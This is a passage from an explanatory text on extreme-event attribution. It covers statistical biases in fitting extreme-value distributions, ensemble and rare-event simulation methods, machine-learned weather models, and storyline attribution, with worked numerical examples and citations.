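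Infinite ratios occur in practice. In 2018 De Bilt, in the Netherlands, broke its record for the highest daily mean temperature by 1.6 °C. The fitted model put the return period at very roughly 300 years in the current climate, but the temperature was far above the model's upper bound for 1900, so its probability then was zero. Philip and colleagues preferred to call the event extremely unlikely around 1900, because a probability of exactly zero depends on all the assumptions being right.

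### Testing the method where nothing had changed

One way to check a method like this is to apply it to a climate with constant forcing, where it should find no effect. Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) did this in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, using an 1,800-year control simulation that keeps every forcing at its 1850 level. They divided the simulation into 18 segments, each about as long as an observed record, and fitted the model to each segment for three kinds of extreme that World Weather Attribution had studied.

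For the hottest week of the year in south-eastern Australia, nearly every segment gave a large positive slope, with a median of 4.9 °C of local warming per degree of global warming. For the hottest June days in Siberia, the median was 1.1 °C per degree, and some segments reached about 4 °C. For two-year droughts in Madagascar, the slopes varied widely but centred on zero.

Sherman and colleagues think the Australian result probably arises because internal variability, such as El Niño, affects both Australian heat and global temperature. If a natural swing warms Australian heatwaves by 1 °C and the planet by 0.2 °C, the fitted slope will be 5. Four-year smoothing reduces this effect but does not remove it. They conclude that a nonzero slope does not by itself show human influence, and that internal variability can bias the slope even when humans do have an effect.

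The bias should be much smaller in the real record than a slope of 4.9 suggests, because forcing caused most of the variation in global temperature over the past century. Suppose, for illustration, that forced warming gives the smoothed global temperature a standard deviation of 0.3 °C over the record, and that internal swings add an independent 0.07 °C. The fitted slope is then roughly an average of the forced and internal slopes, weighted by the two temperature variances, 0.09 and 0.005. If the forced slope is 1.5 and the internal one is 4.9, the estimate will be about 1.7. The bias would be larger in a short record or one from a period with little warming.

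Simulations with forcing support this. In 35 historical runs of the same climate model, the median Australian slope was 0.4, compared with an observed slope close to 2. Sherman and colleagues suspect that internal variability raised the observed value, but the model may also underestimate how fast Australian heat responds to warming.

They also measured how often a record of this length justifies including global temperature in the model. Adding any parameter improves the fit a little, so they used a likelihood ratio test to check whether the improvement was larger than chance would usually produce. In the simulations with forcing, the improvement passed this test in 33 of 35 runs for Siberian heat but only 5 of 35 for Australian heat. It passed in none for drought in Madagascar, where the fit estimated four parameters from only 14 data points. If the model is realistic, the test has high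 statistical power with a single record for Siberia and very little for the other two.

Sherman and colleagues recommend adding covariates for El Niño and other natural swings, and testing each application on simulations with and without human forcing. However, a short record may not have enough data to estimate the extra parameters. Using carbon dioxide as the covariate would avoid the shared influence of El Niño, although temperature lags behind carbon dioxide. It would not help if a slow natural swing happened to warm a region while carbon dioxide was rising. Sherman and colleagues also stress that they tested only the part of World Weather Attribution's procedure that uses observations, and that group also requires evidence from climate models.

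### When the fitted ceiling is too low

Short records cause a different bias. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature* (Zeder, Sippel and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a large ensemble of climate simulations and on artificial data, for which the true values are known. Fits to short records generally underestimated the temperature of very rare heatwaves and therefore overestimated their return periods. These biases have grown in recent decades as the warming signal has strengthened.

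Part of the reason is that a short record usually lacks the rare events that show how far the tail extends. A 50-year record has about a 78% chance of containing no 200-year event. The fitted upper bound then tends to be too close to the highest observed value.

A modest error in the shape can put the ceiling too low, which can make an event look too rare today and exaggerate the human influence on it. Suppose the true shape in the town above is −0.2, but the fit gives −0.3 and gets everything else right. An event with a true return period of 100 years would then appear to have one of about 2,300 years. It would also appear impossible without global warming, although the true probability ratio is about 200.

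### Studying a place because it has just had an extreme

Researchers usually study an extreme because it has just happened, so the event determines when the record ends. Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, treat this as a stopping rule, in which the data determine when collection stops. An analysis that ignores the rule overestimates how often such events occur if it includes the triggering event, and underestimates it if it leaves that event out.

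The bias can be large when the probability is estimated from a simple count. Suppose researchers in many towns each wait for their first 100-year flood, then estimate the annual probability as one divided by the number of years recorded. The true probability is 1%, but their estimates will average 4.7%, because the towns where the flood came early give very high estimates. If they leave the flood out, every estimate will be zero. Fitting a GEV distribution to every year reduces both errors but does not remove them.

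The event that triggers a study can also change the estimated trend, since it comes at the end of the record, when the planet is warmest. Smith fitted the same model to the hottest day of each year in the Pacific Northwest, first with data up to 2020 and then with the record 2021 heatwave included. Including 2021 raised the slope from 1.8 to 2.6 and the shape from −0.47 to −0.13, which together raised the fitted ceiling for 2021 from about 35 °C to about 45 °C. Sherman and colleagues found similar sensitivity at a Siberian station, where the slope was significant only if they included the record set in 2020.

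Researchers disagree about whether to include the event in the fit. Philip and colleagues leave it out, so that the fit shows what they could have known before the event happened, but they require every fit to give the event a probability above zero, because it did happen. Smith reports that World Weather Attribution later accepted including the event if its definition does not depend on the event itself. A study of the hottest day over a whole country could meet this condition, but a study of the area that happened to be hottest would not.

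Smith prefers to leave the 2021 heatwave out, as statisticians normally do with an event when they test a prediction of it. Two of three tests rejected the model at the 5% level when the heatwave was included, and none did when it was excluded. Smith also suggests calculating the ratio for the previous record, as the study of the 2003 European heatwave did, because this requires less extrapolation.

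Miralles and Davison instead include the stopping rule in the calculation. One way is to treat the earlier years as a sample that had to stay below the triggering level, and the last year as one that had to exceed it. In their simulations, accounting for the rule gave substantially more accurate estimates of the 200-year level. Including the rule requires researchers to specify what would have triggered a study, which is difficult if they decided to do the study only after seeing the damage.

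The choice of place causes a similar bias. Among 1,000 towns with independent weather, about ten should have a 100-year event in any given year, even if the climate is stable. A researcher who studies only those ten will find an unusual event at the end of every record. Miralles and Davison show that analyses should account for the other places where the event could have occurred.

### Using neighbouring places and ordinary days

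Data from neighbouring places can reduce several of these problems. The simplest approach is to fit one distribution to all the stations in a region. *Regional Pooling in Extreme Event Attribution Studies* (2023) explains that a larger region gives more precise estimates but is more likely to include places that behave differently, which adds bias. The paper offers statistical tests for choosing stations that are similar enough to combine.

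In *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change*, Gasser, Segers and Ragone (2026) give each grid cell its own location, scale and shape parameters but assume that these vary smoothly between neighbouring cells, so they don't have to draw a boundary around similar places. This pulls unusual estimates towards those of neighbouring cells, especially where a cell's own data are weak. The model also describes how heat spreads between places and persists from day to day. It can therefore estimate the probability of a heatwave that lasts at least three days and covers at least 60% of a region, which separate fits to annual maxima cannot do. Gasser and colleagues applied it to simulations from one climate model, so its accuracy on real observations has yet to be shown.

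Annual maxima also discard most of the days in each summer. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (Meurer, Buschow and colleagues, 2026) instead uses daily data for every summer from 1940 to 2025. It reduces each day's temperature map to one number that measures the strength of widespread heat, then fits a model in which each day's value depends on the previous day's, so ten hot days in a row do not count as ten independent events.

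They fitted this model to climate simulations with and without human forcing, and calculated how much more probable each observed summer was with the forcing than without it. Multiplying these likelihood ratios across years gives the accumulated evidence. This method doesn't require choosing an event to analyze, and it counts cool days as evidence too. In northern Europe, a cool June in 2025 partly offset the evidence from an exceptional July heatwave.

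Meurer and colleagues called the evidence decisive once the accumulated ratio exceeded 150. The ratio passed that threshold in 1962 in central Europe and 1964 in southern Europe. In northern Europe it has stayed above 150 only since 2021. By 2025 the ratio for southern Europe had reached about 2 × 10²⁶.

The 1960s dates rely on hindsight, and Meurer and colleagues acknowledge this by describing them as what one could have proven with today's knowledge. They defined a hot day by the temperature exceeded on 5% of summer days over the whole period, including the hot recent decades. Under human forcing, fewer than 5% of summer days should exceed that threshold in the early decades. A lack of very hot days in the 1950s therefore counts as evidence of human influence, but nobody could have known this at the time.

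In a second version, they let the threshold rise with the general warming. The likelihood ratios for most summers were then close to 1, and they found no reliable change in the tail beyond the overall shift. This somewhat supports the standard assumption that σ and ξ stay constant, although a small change in the tail would be hard to detect.

### Starting from climate models

Researchers can also use climate models to narrow the range of plausible parameters before they look at the local record. Werner, Cozian and colleagues (2026) did this for France in *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure*. They fitted a GEV distribution to output from each of 28 climate models, with the mean temperature of Europe as the covariate, and let both its location and scale change with warming. The average and spread of the 28 sets of parameters formed a prior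 distribution for the parameters, which they then updated with observed temperatures at each grid cell using Bayes' theorem.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the local record gives a shape of −0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, and climate models provide a prior of −0.2 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error gives −0.22, with a standard error of about 0.045. In the town above, the ratio for the 1 in 100 event then falls from infinity to about 1,100. The ratio is still very uncertain, because shapes on both sides of −0.25 remain plausible.

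Even without a prior from climate models, a Bayesian fit rarely gives a probability of exactly zero, because it averages over many possible upper bounds. The result can still be too unstable to use. In Smith's Bayesian analysis of the 2021 heatwave, 99.8% of the sampled parameter sets gave an inverse ratio, p₀/p₁, of zero, so the remaining 0.2% determined the average.

Werner and colleagues estimate that the upper limit for the hottest day of the year at one grid cell in France was about 44 °C in the twentieth century and will be about 52 °C by 2100 under fairly high emissions. This limit is much less certain than the median of the annual maxima, which rises from about 33 °C to 42 °C. Their method treats the climate models as statistically indistinguishable from the real climate. If most of the models share an error in the tail, the prior built from them will contain it too, and a short local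 record may not correct it.

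## Simulating the world without the cause

Climate models can simulate many more years than local records cover. Researchers run a model many times with today's forcing and many times with human influence removed, then count how often the event occurs in each set of runs. The counts give p₁ and p₀ directly, so researchers do not need to fit a tail or assume that rare extremes have changed in the same way as moderate ones. They do have to assume that the model produces realistic extremes in both climates.

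Each set is a large ensemble of runs that differ only in small details of their starting weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these differences grow, and after about two weeks the runs' weather has almost nothing in common. Each run is then a separate sample of what could have happened.

### The English floods of autumn 2000

The autumn of 2000 was the wettest in England and Wales since records began in 1766, and floods damaged nearly 10,000 properties. *Anthropogenic greenhouse gas contribution to flood risk in England and Wales* (Pall, Aina and colleagues, 2011) estimated how much greenhouse gases had raised the flood risk. Floods depend on smaller weather systems than the 2003 European heatwave did, so Pall and colleagues used a finer model than the heatwave study had and let the variability change too.

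Their model simulated only the atmosphere, so they had to supply the sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. For the actual world, they used those observed in 2000. For the counterfactual world, they estimated how much cooler the sea would have been without greenhouse warming. They took maps of this warming from four climate models that include the ocean, and used earlier fingerprint regressions to scale each map to the observations. The regressions left the size of the warming uncertain, so they chose ten equally likely values for each map, which gave 40 versions of a cooler sea.

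They subtracted each version from the observed sea temperatures, extended the sea ice to match the colder water, and lowered greenhouse gases to 1900 levels. Volunteers then ran the model on their own computers through the climateprediction.net project. They produced 2,268 simulations of the actual year and 8,557 counterfactual simulations, with between 2,070 and 2,170 for each of the four maps.

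Flooding depends on how wet the ground already is as well as on the latest storm, so Pall and colleagues fed the simulated rain into a model of river runoff. They counted the simulated autumns in which daily runoff exceeded the highest value for autumn 2000, which they had reconstructed from rainfall data with the same runoff model. Greenhouse gases had raised the risk by more than a fifth (a probability ratio above 1.2) in 90% of their estimates, and the ratio was above 1.9 in about two-thirds.

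The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much cooler the sea would have been. Sampling error also widens it, since each of the 40 versions of the cooler sea had only about 214 runs. A much simpler calculation, based on how much less water vapour cooler air would hold, gave a 33% increase in the probability of severe daily rain. Pall and colleagues considered the two results roughly consistent.

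Subtracting a warming pattern assumes that natural swings such as El Niño would have been the same without the warming. Pall and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that the rain of autumn 2000 depended little on those swings. It would be harder to defend for a drought caused by El Niño. The result also covers only greenhouse gases, and other human influences, such as sulphur particles, could have changed the risk too.

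### How precise a ratio of counts is

The sampling error of the probability ratio depends almost entirely on the number of events counted. A count of k rare events has a standard deviation of about √k, which is a relative error of 1/√k. For small errors, the relative error of a number is also the error of its logarithm. The log of the ratio is the difference between two logs, and independent errors add as squares, so its standard error is

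√(1/k₁ + 1/k₀),

where k₁ is the count with human influence and k₀ the count without it, from equal numbers of runs.

Suppose there are 10,000 runs of each world, with 30 events in the actual world and 10 in the counterfactual one. The ratio is 3, and the standard error of its log is 0.365. Multiplying that error by 1.96 and converting back from logs gives a factor of 2.05, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.1. The table shows how the interval would narrow with more runs. The formula is only a rough guide for counts as small as those in the first row.

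| Runs in each world | Events with human influence | Events without it | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 to 29 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 100 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

The smaller count contributes three-quarters of the variance in every row, so extra counterfactual runs reduce it more than extra runs of the actual world. If the event never occurs in the counterfactual runs, the estimated ratio is infinite, but researchers can still give a lower bound. With counts of 30 and 0, the ratio is at least about 10 with 95% confidence.

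Estimating a ratio of 3 to within a factor of 1.5 takes about 31 runs of each world for every year of the event's old return period, or about 3,100 runs per world for a once-a-century event and 31,000 for a once-a-millennium one. Few research groups have enough computing time for that many runs of a detailed climate model, so researchers have looked for ways to simulate rare events with less computation.

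### Reusing forecasts

Forecasting centres routinely rerun their systems for past years to check how well they would have predicted the weather. These reruns contain much plausible weather that never happened. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues pooled them in a method they called UNSEEN, described in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (2017).

In January 2014 south-east England had 30% more rain than in any previous January for over a century. Thompson and colleagues collected forecasts for 1980 to 2015 from the UK Met Office's climate prediction system, with 40 runs of 11 or 16 months for each start date. This gave them more than 100 times as many simulated winter months as observed ones for the same period. They estimated a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the region's rainfall record, and a 34% chance that this would happen in at least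 one of four English regions.

The larger sample greatly reduced the uncertainty about how likely extreme rainfall is. With samples only as long as the 35-year record, the uncertainty range still allowed a 1% annual chance of a month with 234 mm of rain. In the full set of simulations, the chance was only 0.05%.

Even this set had too few events to estimate annual chances below about 0.1%. It also came from one model and represented only the current climate. UNSEEN therefore estimates p₁, and researchers would need a matching set of counterfactual runs to calculate a probability ratio.

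### Restarting runs before an extreme

Large ensembles have the same difficulty with very rare events. Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, searched 30 runs of one climate model, covering 2005 to 2035 (930 simulated years in total), for a heatwave like the one in the Pacific Northwest in 2021. Only one simulated heatwave had temperatures as far above normal for the time of year as in 2021, and none did once they allowed for the model's slightly excessive variability.

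They then used ensemble boosting, which concentrates computing time on periods when a heatwave is already likely. They restarted the model between five days and about three weeks before the peak of each of the five strongest heatwaves, at least 100 times for each starting day. The restarts differed only by changes about the size of the computer's rounding errors. For one heatwave they examined closely, restarting about 12 days ahead worked best. With less than a week, the runs had too little time to diverge, and with more than two weeks, most no longer developed a severe heatwave. Four of the five heatwaves had boosted versions that exceeded the 2021 event even after the adjustment for variability.

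This showed that the model could produce such a heatwave, but not how often. The restarted runs are a biased sample, since they all begin shortly before an extreme. Bloin-Wibe, Noyelle and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating return periods for extreme events in climate models through Ensemble Boosting*, found a way to correct for this. Suppose the original heatwaves all exceeded a level that the model reaches once in 50 years. If 40% of the restarted runs reach that level again and 1% reach a much higher one, the estimated annual probability of the higher level is

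1/50 × 0.01/0.40 = 1/2,000.

With this method, the estimated return period of the 2021 heatwave in the model's present climate is 2,500 years (range 2,000 to 4,000). In a test with constant pre-industrial forcing, the method's results agreed with those of a 4,000-year simulation and took about a sixth of the computing time.

The method assumes that the conditions before the chosen heatwaves are typical of those that could lead to an even worse one. This is a strong assumption when there are few original events. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses 3,600 boosted heatwaves for the Paris region, all generated from three originals. If the worst heatwaves arise from some other weather pattern, adding restarts would not reveal it.

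### Copying the promising runs

Rare-event algorithms repeat the selection throughout the simulation. Researchers start a few hundred runs and pause them every few simulated days. They score each run by how likely it seems to end in the extreme, then copy the high-scoring runs and stop some of the low-scoring ones. Small random changes make the copies diverge. The algorithm adjusts each run's weight to keep the probabilities right. If it splits a run into three copies, for example, each copy counts for a third as much. *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (2017) applied this method to heatwaves, and *Rare event algorithm study of extreme warm summers and heat waves* (2020) used it in a realistic climate model.

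The simplest score is the current temperature. This works for unusually hot seasons, because a summer that has been hot so far is more likely to end up unusually hot, but it fails for week-long heatwaves, because today's temperature poorly predicts the temperature in two or three weeks.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) replaced that score with a forecast from a machine-learned weather model. They trained it on 100 simulated years from a fairly simple climate model, then used its forecasts to choose which of the climate model's runs to copy. With only 400 runs, they accurately estimated return periods for heatwaves in France and the US Midwest, up to the longest they could check against 50,000 ordinary runs. An ordinary ensemble of 400 runs was accurate only for return periods up to about 50 years. When they used temperature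 as the score, the algorithm produced hardly any heatwaves rarer than once a century, which wrongly suggested an upper limit.

For a 10,000-year event, the new method was generally over 100 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, although for France the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 and then fell to 10. Lancelin and colleagues also fitted an extreme-value distribution to 400 ordinary runs. The correct answer lay within the fit's uncertainty range, but for the rarest events that range was up to four times as wide as the new method's.

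In 50,000 ordinary runs, the machine-learned model alone gave the wrong return periods for heatwaves, even for events that happen about once a decade. Its forecasts were still useful for choosing which runs to copy, because a poor choice wastes computing time but does not bias the probabilities. All the weather in the final sample came from the physics-based model. However, these tests used a constant climate, and they checked the algorithm against the climate model without checking that model against the real world.

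### Machine-learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models can be thousands of times faster than conventional ones, so researchers would like to use them to generate the ensembles. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) made 7,424 forecasts from each day of that summer. Of the observed heat extremes, 5.8% fell outside the range of a conventional ensemble of 50 forecasts, but only 0.6% fell outside the range of the large ensemble.

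Across 30% of the world's land, extremes in the large ensemble also lay outside the range that Risser and colleagues obtained by fitting a GEV distribution to the 50 conventional forecasts. This suggests that extrapolating from a small sample can miss plausible extremes. But the models themselves may explain part of the difference, because the machine-learned model receives no information about the land surface, such as soil moisture.

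Risser and colleagues used short forecasts starting from the actual weather of 2023, so they could estimate how much hotter that summer might have been, but not how often such a summer should occur. Attribution also requires a model that works in a climate without human influence, but most machine-learning weather models are trained on data from recent decades, when the planet had already warmed considerably.

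*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight such models behave outside their training climate. Developers trained all eight on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2014, then ran them with observed sea temperatures up to 2024. The models could not use carbon dioxide as an input, because its steady rise can reveal the date and let a model memorise when events such as El Niños happened. Most of the eight matched the average climate better than a conventional physics-based model did, but several underestimated the warming trend.

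The differences were much larger when Henn and colleagues made the sea 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere. On physical grounds, the land should then warm more than the sea. Some models came close to this result, including Google's NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with physical equations. In two models the land warmed no more than the sea, and in three it cooled, which is implausible. Attribution requires simulating a cooler world, but a model that has not learned how land responds to sea temperature is likely to fail there too.

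*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that a climate model was 0.35 °C too cold on average even though it was trained with carbon dioxide. Its temperatures resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. If the simulated present is too close to the past, the probability ratio for heat will usually be too low.

Training on the output of conventional climate models avoids part of this difficulty, because those models can simulate a pre-industrial climate. Bouabid and colleagues trained their model on simulations of pre-industrial, historical and future climates, so its training data covers both of the worlds needed for attribution. However, it outputs only monthly averages and reproduces the errors of the climate model it was trained on.

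Even with such a fast model, ordinary sampling can be an inefficient way to find rare events. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) instead steers the model from Bouabid and colleagues towards them. In that paper, only 2 of 16 ordinary sampling runs produced any example of the most extreme event, and each of those produced just one.

Machine-learned models can also reproduce ordinary weather well but do worse on extremes. In *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026) found that their models matched the climate's general statistics very well, but some extreme rainfall events fell outside the models' uncertainty ranges.

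*Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) describes early attribution experiments with cBottle, a machine-learned model from the chip company NVIDIA that can estimate the probability density of a weather pattern directly, without counting occurrences. The results are encouraging, according to the paper, but a version of cBottle was one of the three models that cooled the land when the sea warmed. As of late 2026, machine-learned models are more convincing for exploring extremes in the present climate, or for guiding a physics-based model, than for simulating the counterfactual world on their own.

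### Why more runs cannot correct the model

Extra runs reduce sampling error but leave errors in the model unchanged. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, human influence has raised them by 1 °C, and the event is a summer 2 °C above the old average. The true probability of the event is 15.9% with human influence and 2.3% without it, a ratio of 7. Now suppose a model has the right warming but a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. In the model, the probabilities are 7.7% and 0.2%, a ratio of 36.

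With 10,000 runs of each world, the 95% interval for the model's ratio would be about 23 to 55. With a million runs of each, it would be 34 to 37. Both intervals exclude the true ratio of 7, and the larger ensemble only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The model has the same error in both worlds, but dividing one probability by the other does not cancel it.

Bellprat and Doblas-Reyes, in *Attribution of extreme weather and climate events overestimated by unreliable climate simulations*, studied this problem with artificial data. They found that ensembles tend to have too little variability, which systematically increases the estimated attributable risk. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where they worked, added that climate change was still an important factor in recent extremes, even if some studies had overestimated its role.

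Bellprat, Guemas and colleagues (2019), in *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution*, tested models used in real attribution studies for reliability, a concept from weather forecasting. If a reliable model gives a 20% chance of a hot summer in many different years, about 20% of those summers should turn out hot. In parts of central Africa, the models fell well short of this standard.

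At one place in Sudan, 15 runs of a Met Office model followed the changes in sea temperature so closely that they differed little from one another, and the observations often fell outside their range. In these runs, the fraction of attributable risk for a hot summer in 2003 was almost 1, even though temperatures under natural forcings alone would exceed the threshold about one year in five. The probabilities were still unreliable with four models or with an ensemble of 100 runs. Bellprat and colleagues concluded that the models or the experimental design probably had a common flaw.

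They then adjusted the ensemble's spread and its average response to match the observations, treating year-to-year variations separately from the long-term trend. This lowered the attributable risk in Sudan and many other regions but raised it in some, including central Europe and Brazil. But they could correct the long-term trend only in the runs with human influence, because there are no observations of a world without it. They also warned that the method probably cannot fix physical errors, such as storm tracks in the wrong place.

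### Testing a model in the tail and under changed forcing

World Weather Attribution requires a model to pass three tests before using it in a study, as van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned from five years of extreme weather ‘rapid attribution’*. The model must be able, in principle, to represent the type of extreme. Its simulated extremes must have statistics compatible with those of observed extremes, and they must arise from similar weather to the observed ones. The group also requires at least two models to pass, since a single model may have the right statistics for the wrong reasons. Weighting the models against each other and against the observations is a further problem.

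Thompson and colleagues compared the mean, standard deviation, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (tail weight) of simulated and observed monthly rainfall. They divided the simulations into samples as long as the observed record and required each observed statistic to lie within the middle 95% of the simulated values. The model passed for south-east England, but this statistical test has little power in the far tail because the observations include so few extremes.

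But a model can pass such a test and be substantially wrong about rare events. Suppose monthly rainfall followed a bell curve and a model's standard deviation was 5% too small. If a month's rainfall had a true chance of 1 in 1,000, the model would put the chance at about 1 in 1,750. With 210 independent months of observations, the number Thompson and colleagues had, a check of the standard deviation would detect the error only about one time in five.

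Researchers can also check a model by comparing its seasonal forecast probabilities with what happened. *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century* proposes doing this with retrospective forecasts, so that an attribution statement comes with a measured reliability. The check works best for events common enough to appear many times in the record, and it tests the model only in climates that have occurred.

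The response to changed forcing is harder to check. Researchers can compare simulated and observed trends, but a model that matches the global average may not match a particular place. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) found that neither machine-learned nor physics-based models reproduced recent trends in extreme heat and drying in the south-western United States. A probability ratio for a heatwave or drought there would be doubtful however many simulations were run.

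Pall and colleagues had to assume that their model's errors in simulating floods were the same with and without greenhouse warming, which they acknowledged was impossible to test explicitly. Physics-based models have an advantage because the laws of motion and energy conservation also hold in a cooler climate. But their grids are too coarse to resolve individual clouds, so they represent clouds with approximations that may not work equally well in both climates. Counting events in two simulated worlds therefore requires a model that researchers can trust both for rare extremes, where observations are scarce, and for a world without greenhouse warming, which they cannot observe.

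## Attribution that takes the weather situation as given

Many extremes depend on an unusual arrangement of winds that climate models reproduce poorly, so comparing how often such events occur in different simulated worlds gives unreliable ratios. The storyline approach avoids part of this problem by taking the weather situation as given and estimating how human influence changed the severity of the resulting event. Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, compares it to an accident investigation, which examines the factors behind one crash, not how often crashes happen. In an early example, researchers studying the 2011 Texas drought and heatwave attributed the heat mainly to a lack of rain linked to unusual Pacific sea temperatures, but estimated that human influence had added about 0.7 °C, or 20% of the heatwave's excess over the 1981–2010 average.

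### Winds and water vapour

The atmosphere's circulation (its large-scale winds, pressure systems and storm tracks) largely determines where it is hot, dry or wet. *Attribution of climate extreme events* (Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd, 2015) points out that forced changes in circulation are small compared with natural swings. Scientists are much more confident about how warming affects heat and moisture, so the paper proposes estimating only those effects.

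For rain, the estimate starts from the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, which implies that air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming. The increase compounds, so 1.3 °C of warming gives 9% and 3 °C gives 22%. Most of the rain in a heavy storm comes from vapour that winds carry in, so if the same winds carry in 9% more vapour, the storm should produce roughly 9% more rain. The increase can be larger, because condensing vapour releases heat that can strengthen the storm. It can also be smaller, especially over land in summer, when there may be too little water to evaporate.

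### Splitting the probability ratio

Let C be the weather situation and E the extreme. The probability ratio for both occurring together is

PR(E and C) = PR(C) × PR(E given C).

The first factor is how much more common the situation has become. The second is how much more likely the extreme has become when the situation occurs. If the extreme can't happen without the situation, the product of the two factors is the full probability ratio for the extreme.

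Suppose a river floods only when a storm stalls over its basin. Storms stall there in 10% of years, and warming has raised the chance that a stalled storm causes a flood from 4% to 6%. If storms stall as often as before, the annual chance of a flood has risen from 0.4% to 0.6%, a ratio of 1.5. But if warming has also cut the frequency of stalled storms from 10% of years to 6%, the annual chance is now 0.36%. The full ratio is then 0.9, so floods have become slightly rarer even though each stalled storm is more likely to cause one.

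A storyline study would report the same conditional ratio of 1.5 in both cases, because it does not estimate whether the situation has become more common. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) says it may be sensible to set the first factor to 1 when little is known about whether it has. Someone studying AI could similarly ask how access to a model changes the outcome of a given attack, without estimating how often people attempt such attacks.

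### How much noise conditioning removes

In return, conditioning can greatly increase the signal-to-noise ratio. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024), in *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem*, calculated the gain for two quantities that follow bell curves, such as a summer's temperature and the amount of blocking. Blocking occurs when a persistent high-pressure system interrupts the usual westerly winds, which often brings heat in summer. It plays the same role here as the second region did in fingerprinting. If the correlation between blocking and temperature is ρ, knowing the amount of blocking reduces the variance of temperature to 1 − ρ² times its original value.

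If warming has not changed the blocking itself, and the summer had an average amount of it, conditioning multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by

1/(1 − ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is about 2.8, which turns a ratio of 2 into about 7. These ratios compare how probable the exact observed temperature is in the two worlds, rather than the chance of exceeding it.

Conditioning can also weaken the result. If warming has shifted the situation as much as the extreme, the factor becomes 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.56 in this example, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5. This could happen in a study of a hot August that takes the preceding hot July as given, because July's temperature already includes some of the warming.

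Buschow and colleagues then analysed central European summers up to 2014, using eight climate models. They counted a ratio of 3 as substantial evidence of human influence and 12 as strong evidence. Only the summers of 2003, 2007 and 2010 reached 3 without conditioning, but more than half of the summers after 1990 did when they conditioned on blocking. The summer of 2014 was only a little over 1 °C warmer than the 1961–1990 average, but it had so little blocking that conditioning made its warmth strong evidence. In 2006, heavy blocking explained much of the heat, so conditioning lowered the ratio.

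Observed blocking showed no significant trend, which supports treating it as unaffected by warming. Several models simulated more blocking than was observed, but excluding the four worst reduced the ratios only slightly.

### Running the same weather in a cooler world

Researchers can hold the weather situation fixed by repeating a successful forecast with different sea temperatures. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in October 2012, and the European forecasting centre had predicted its unusual turn towards the coast. The centre later reran its forecasts from five days before landfall, replacing the observed sea temperatures with the average of the previous 20 years, which was 1 to 1.5 °C cooler along the coast. The track hardly changed, but according to Trenberth and colleagues, the warmer observed sea gave the storm 35% more rain, winds 3.6 metres per second faster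 and a central pressure 7.6 hectopascals lower.

Vapour scaling alone would give only 7% to 11% more rain, so the warm sea must also have strengthened the storm. Trenberth and colleagues attribute only a third to a half of the extra sea warmth to human activity. If rain responded in proportion, human activity would have added roughly 12% to 18% to the rainfall, rather than the full 35%.

A less obvious problem with this method is that almost any change to an extreme storm's starting conditions may weaken it, because such a storm needs many conditions to coincide. Shepherd recommends also changing the conditions in the opposite direction. Gary Lackmann's study of Sandy did so and found that the storm would have been slightly weaker in the climate of 1900 and much stronger in that of 2100. Tandon reports that researchers have since begun to use forecasts for attribution even before an event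 happens.

A forecast model drifts from the real weather after several days, so for longer events researchers can nudge a model, which means repeatedly adding small corrections that pull its winds towards the observed ones. *A Methodology for Attributing the Role of Climate Change in Extreme Events* applies this to the European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian heatwave of 2010. The model simulates each heatwave twice, with and without the past century's warming. The corrections apply only to large-scale winds well above the ground, so the air below can respond to the warming.

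Because both runs follow nearly the same winds, the difference between them is clear even for a single day at a single place. The method cannot show whether warming would have changed those large-scale winds.

### Matching past weather maps

Researchers can also compare an event with real days that had similar weather maps, which they call analogues. The National Academies describe a study of the European winter of 2009/10, which was 1.3 °C colder than normal. For each day of that winter, the researchers found earlier days with similar circulation. At most weather stations those earlier days had been colder, and the difference roughly matched the warming trend. The circulation therefore made the winter cold, but the same circulation would have made it even colder in the past.

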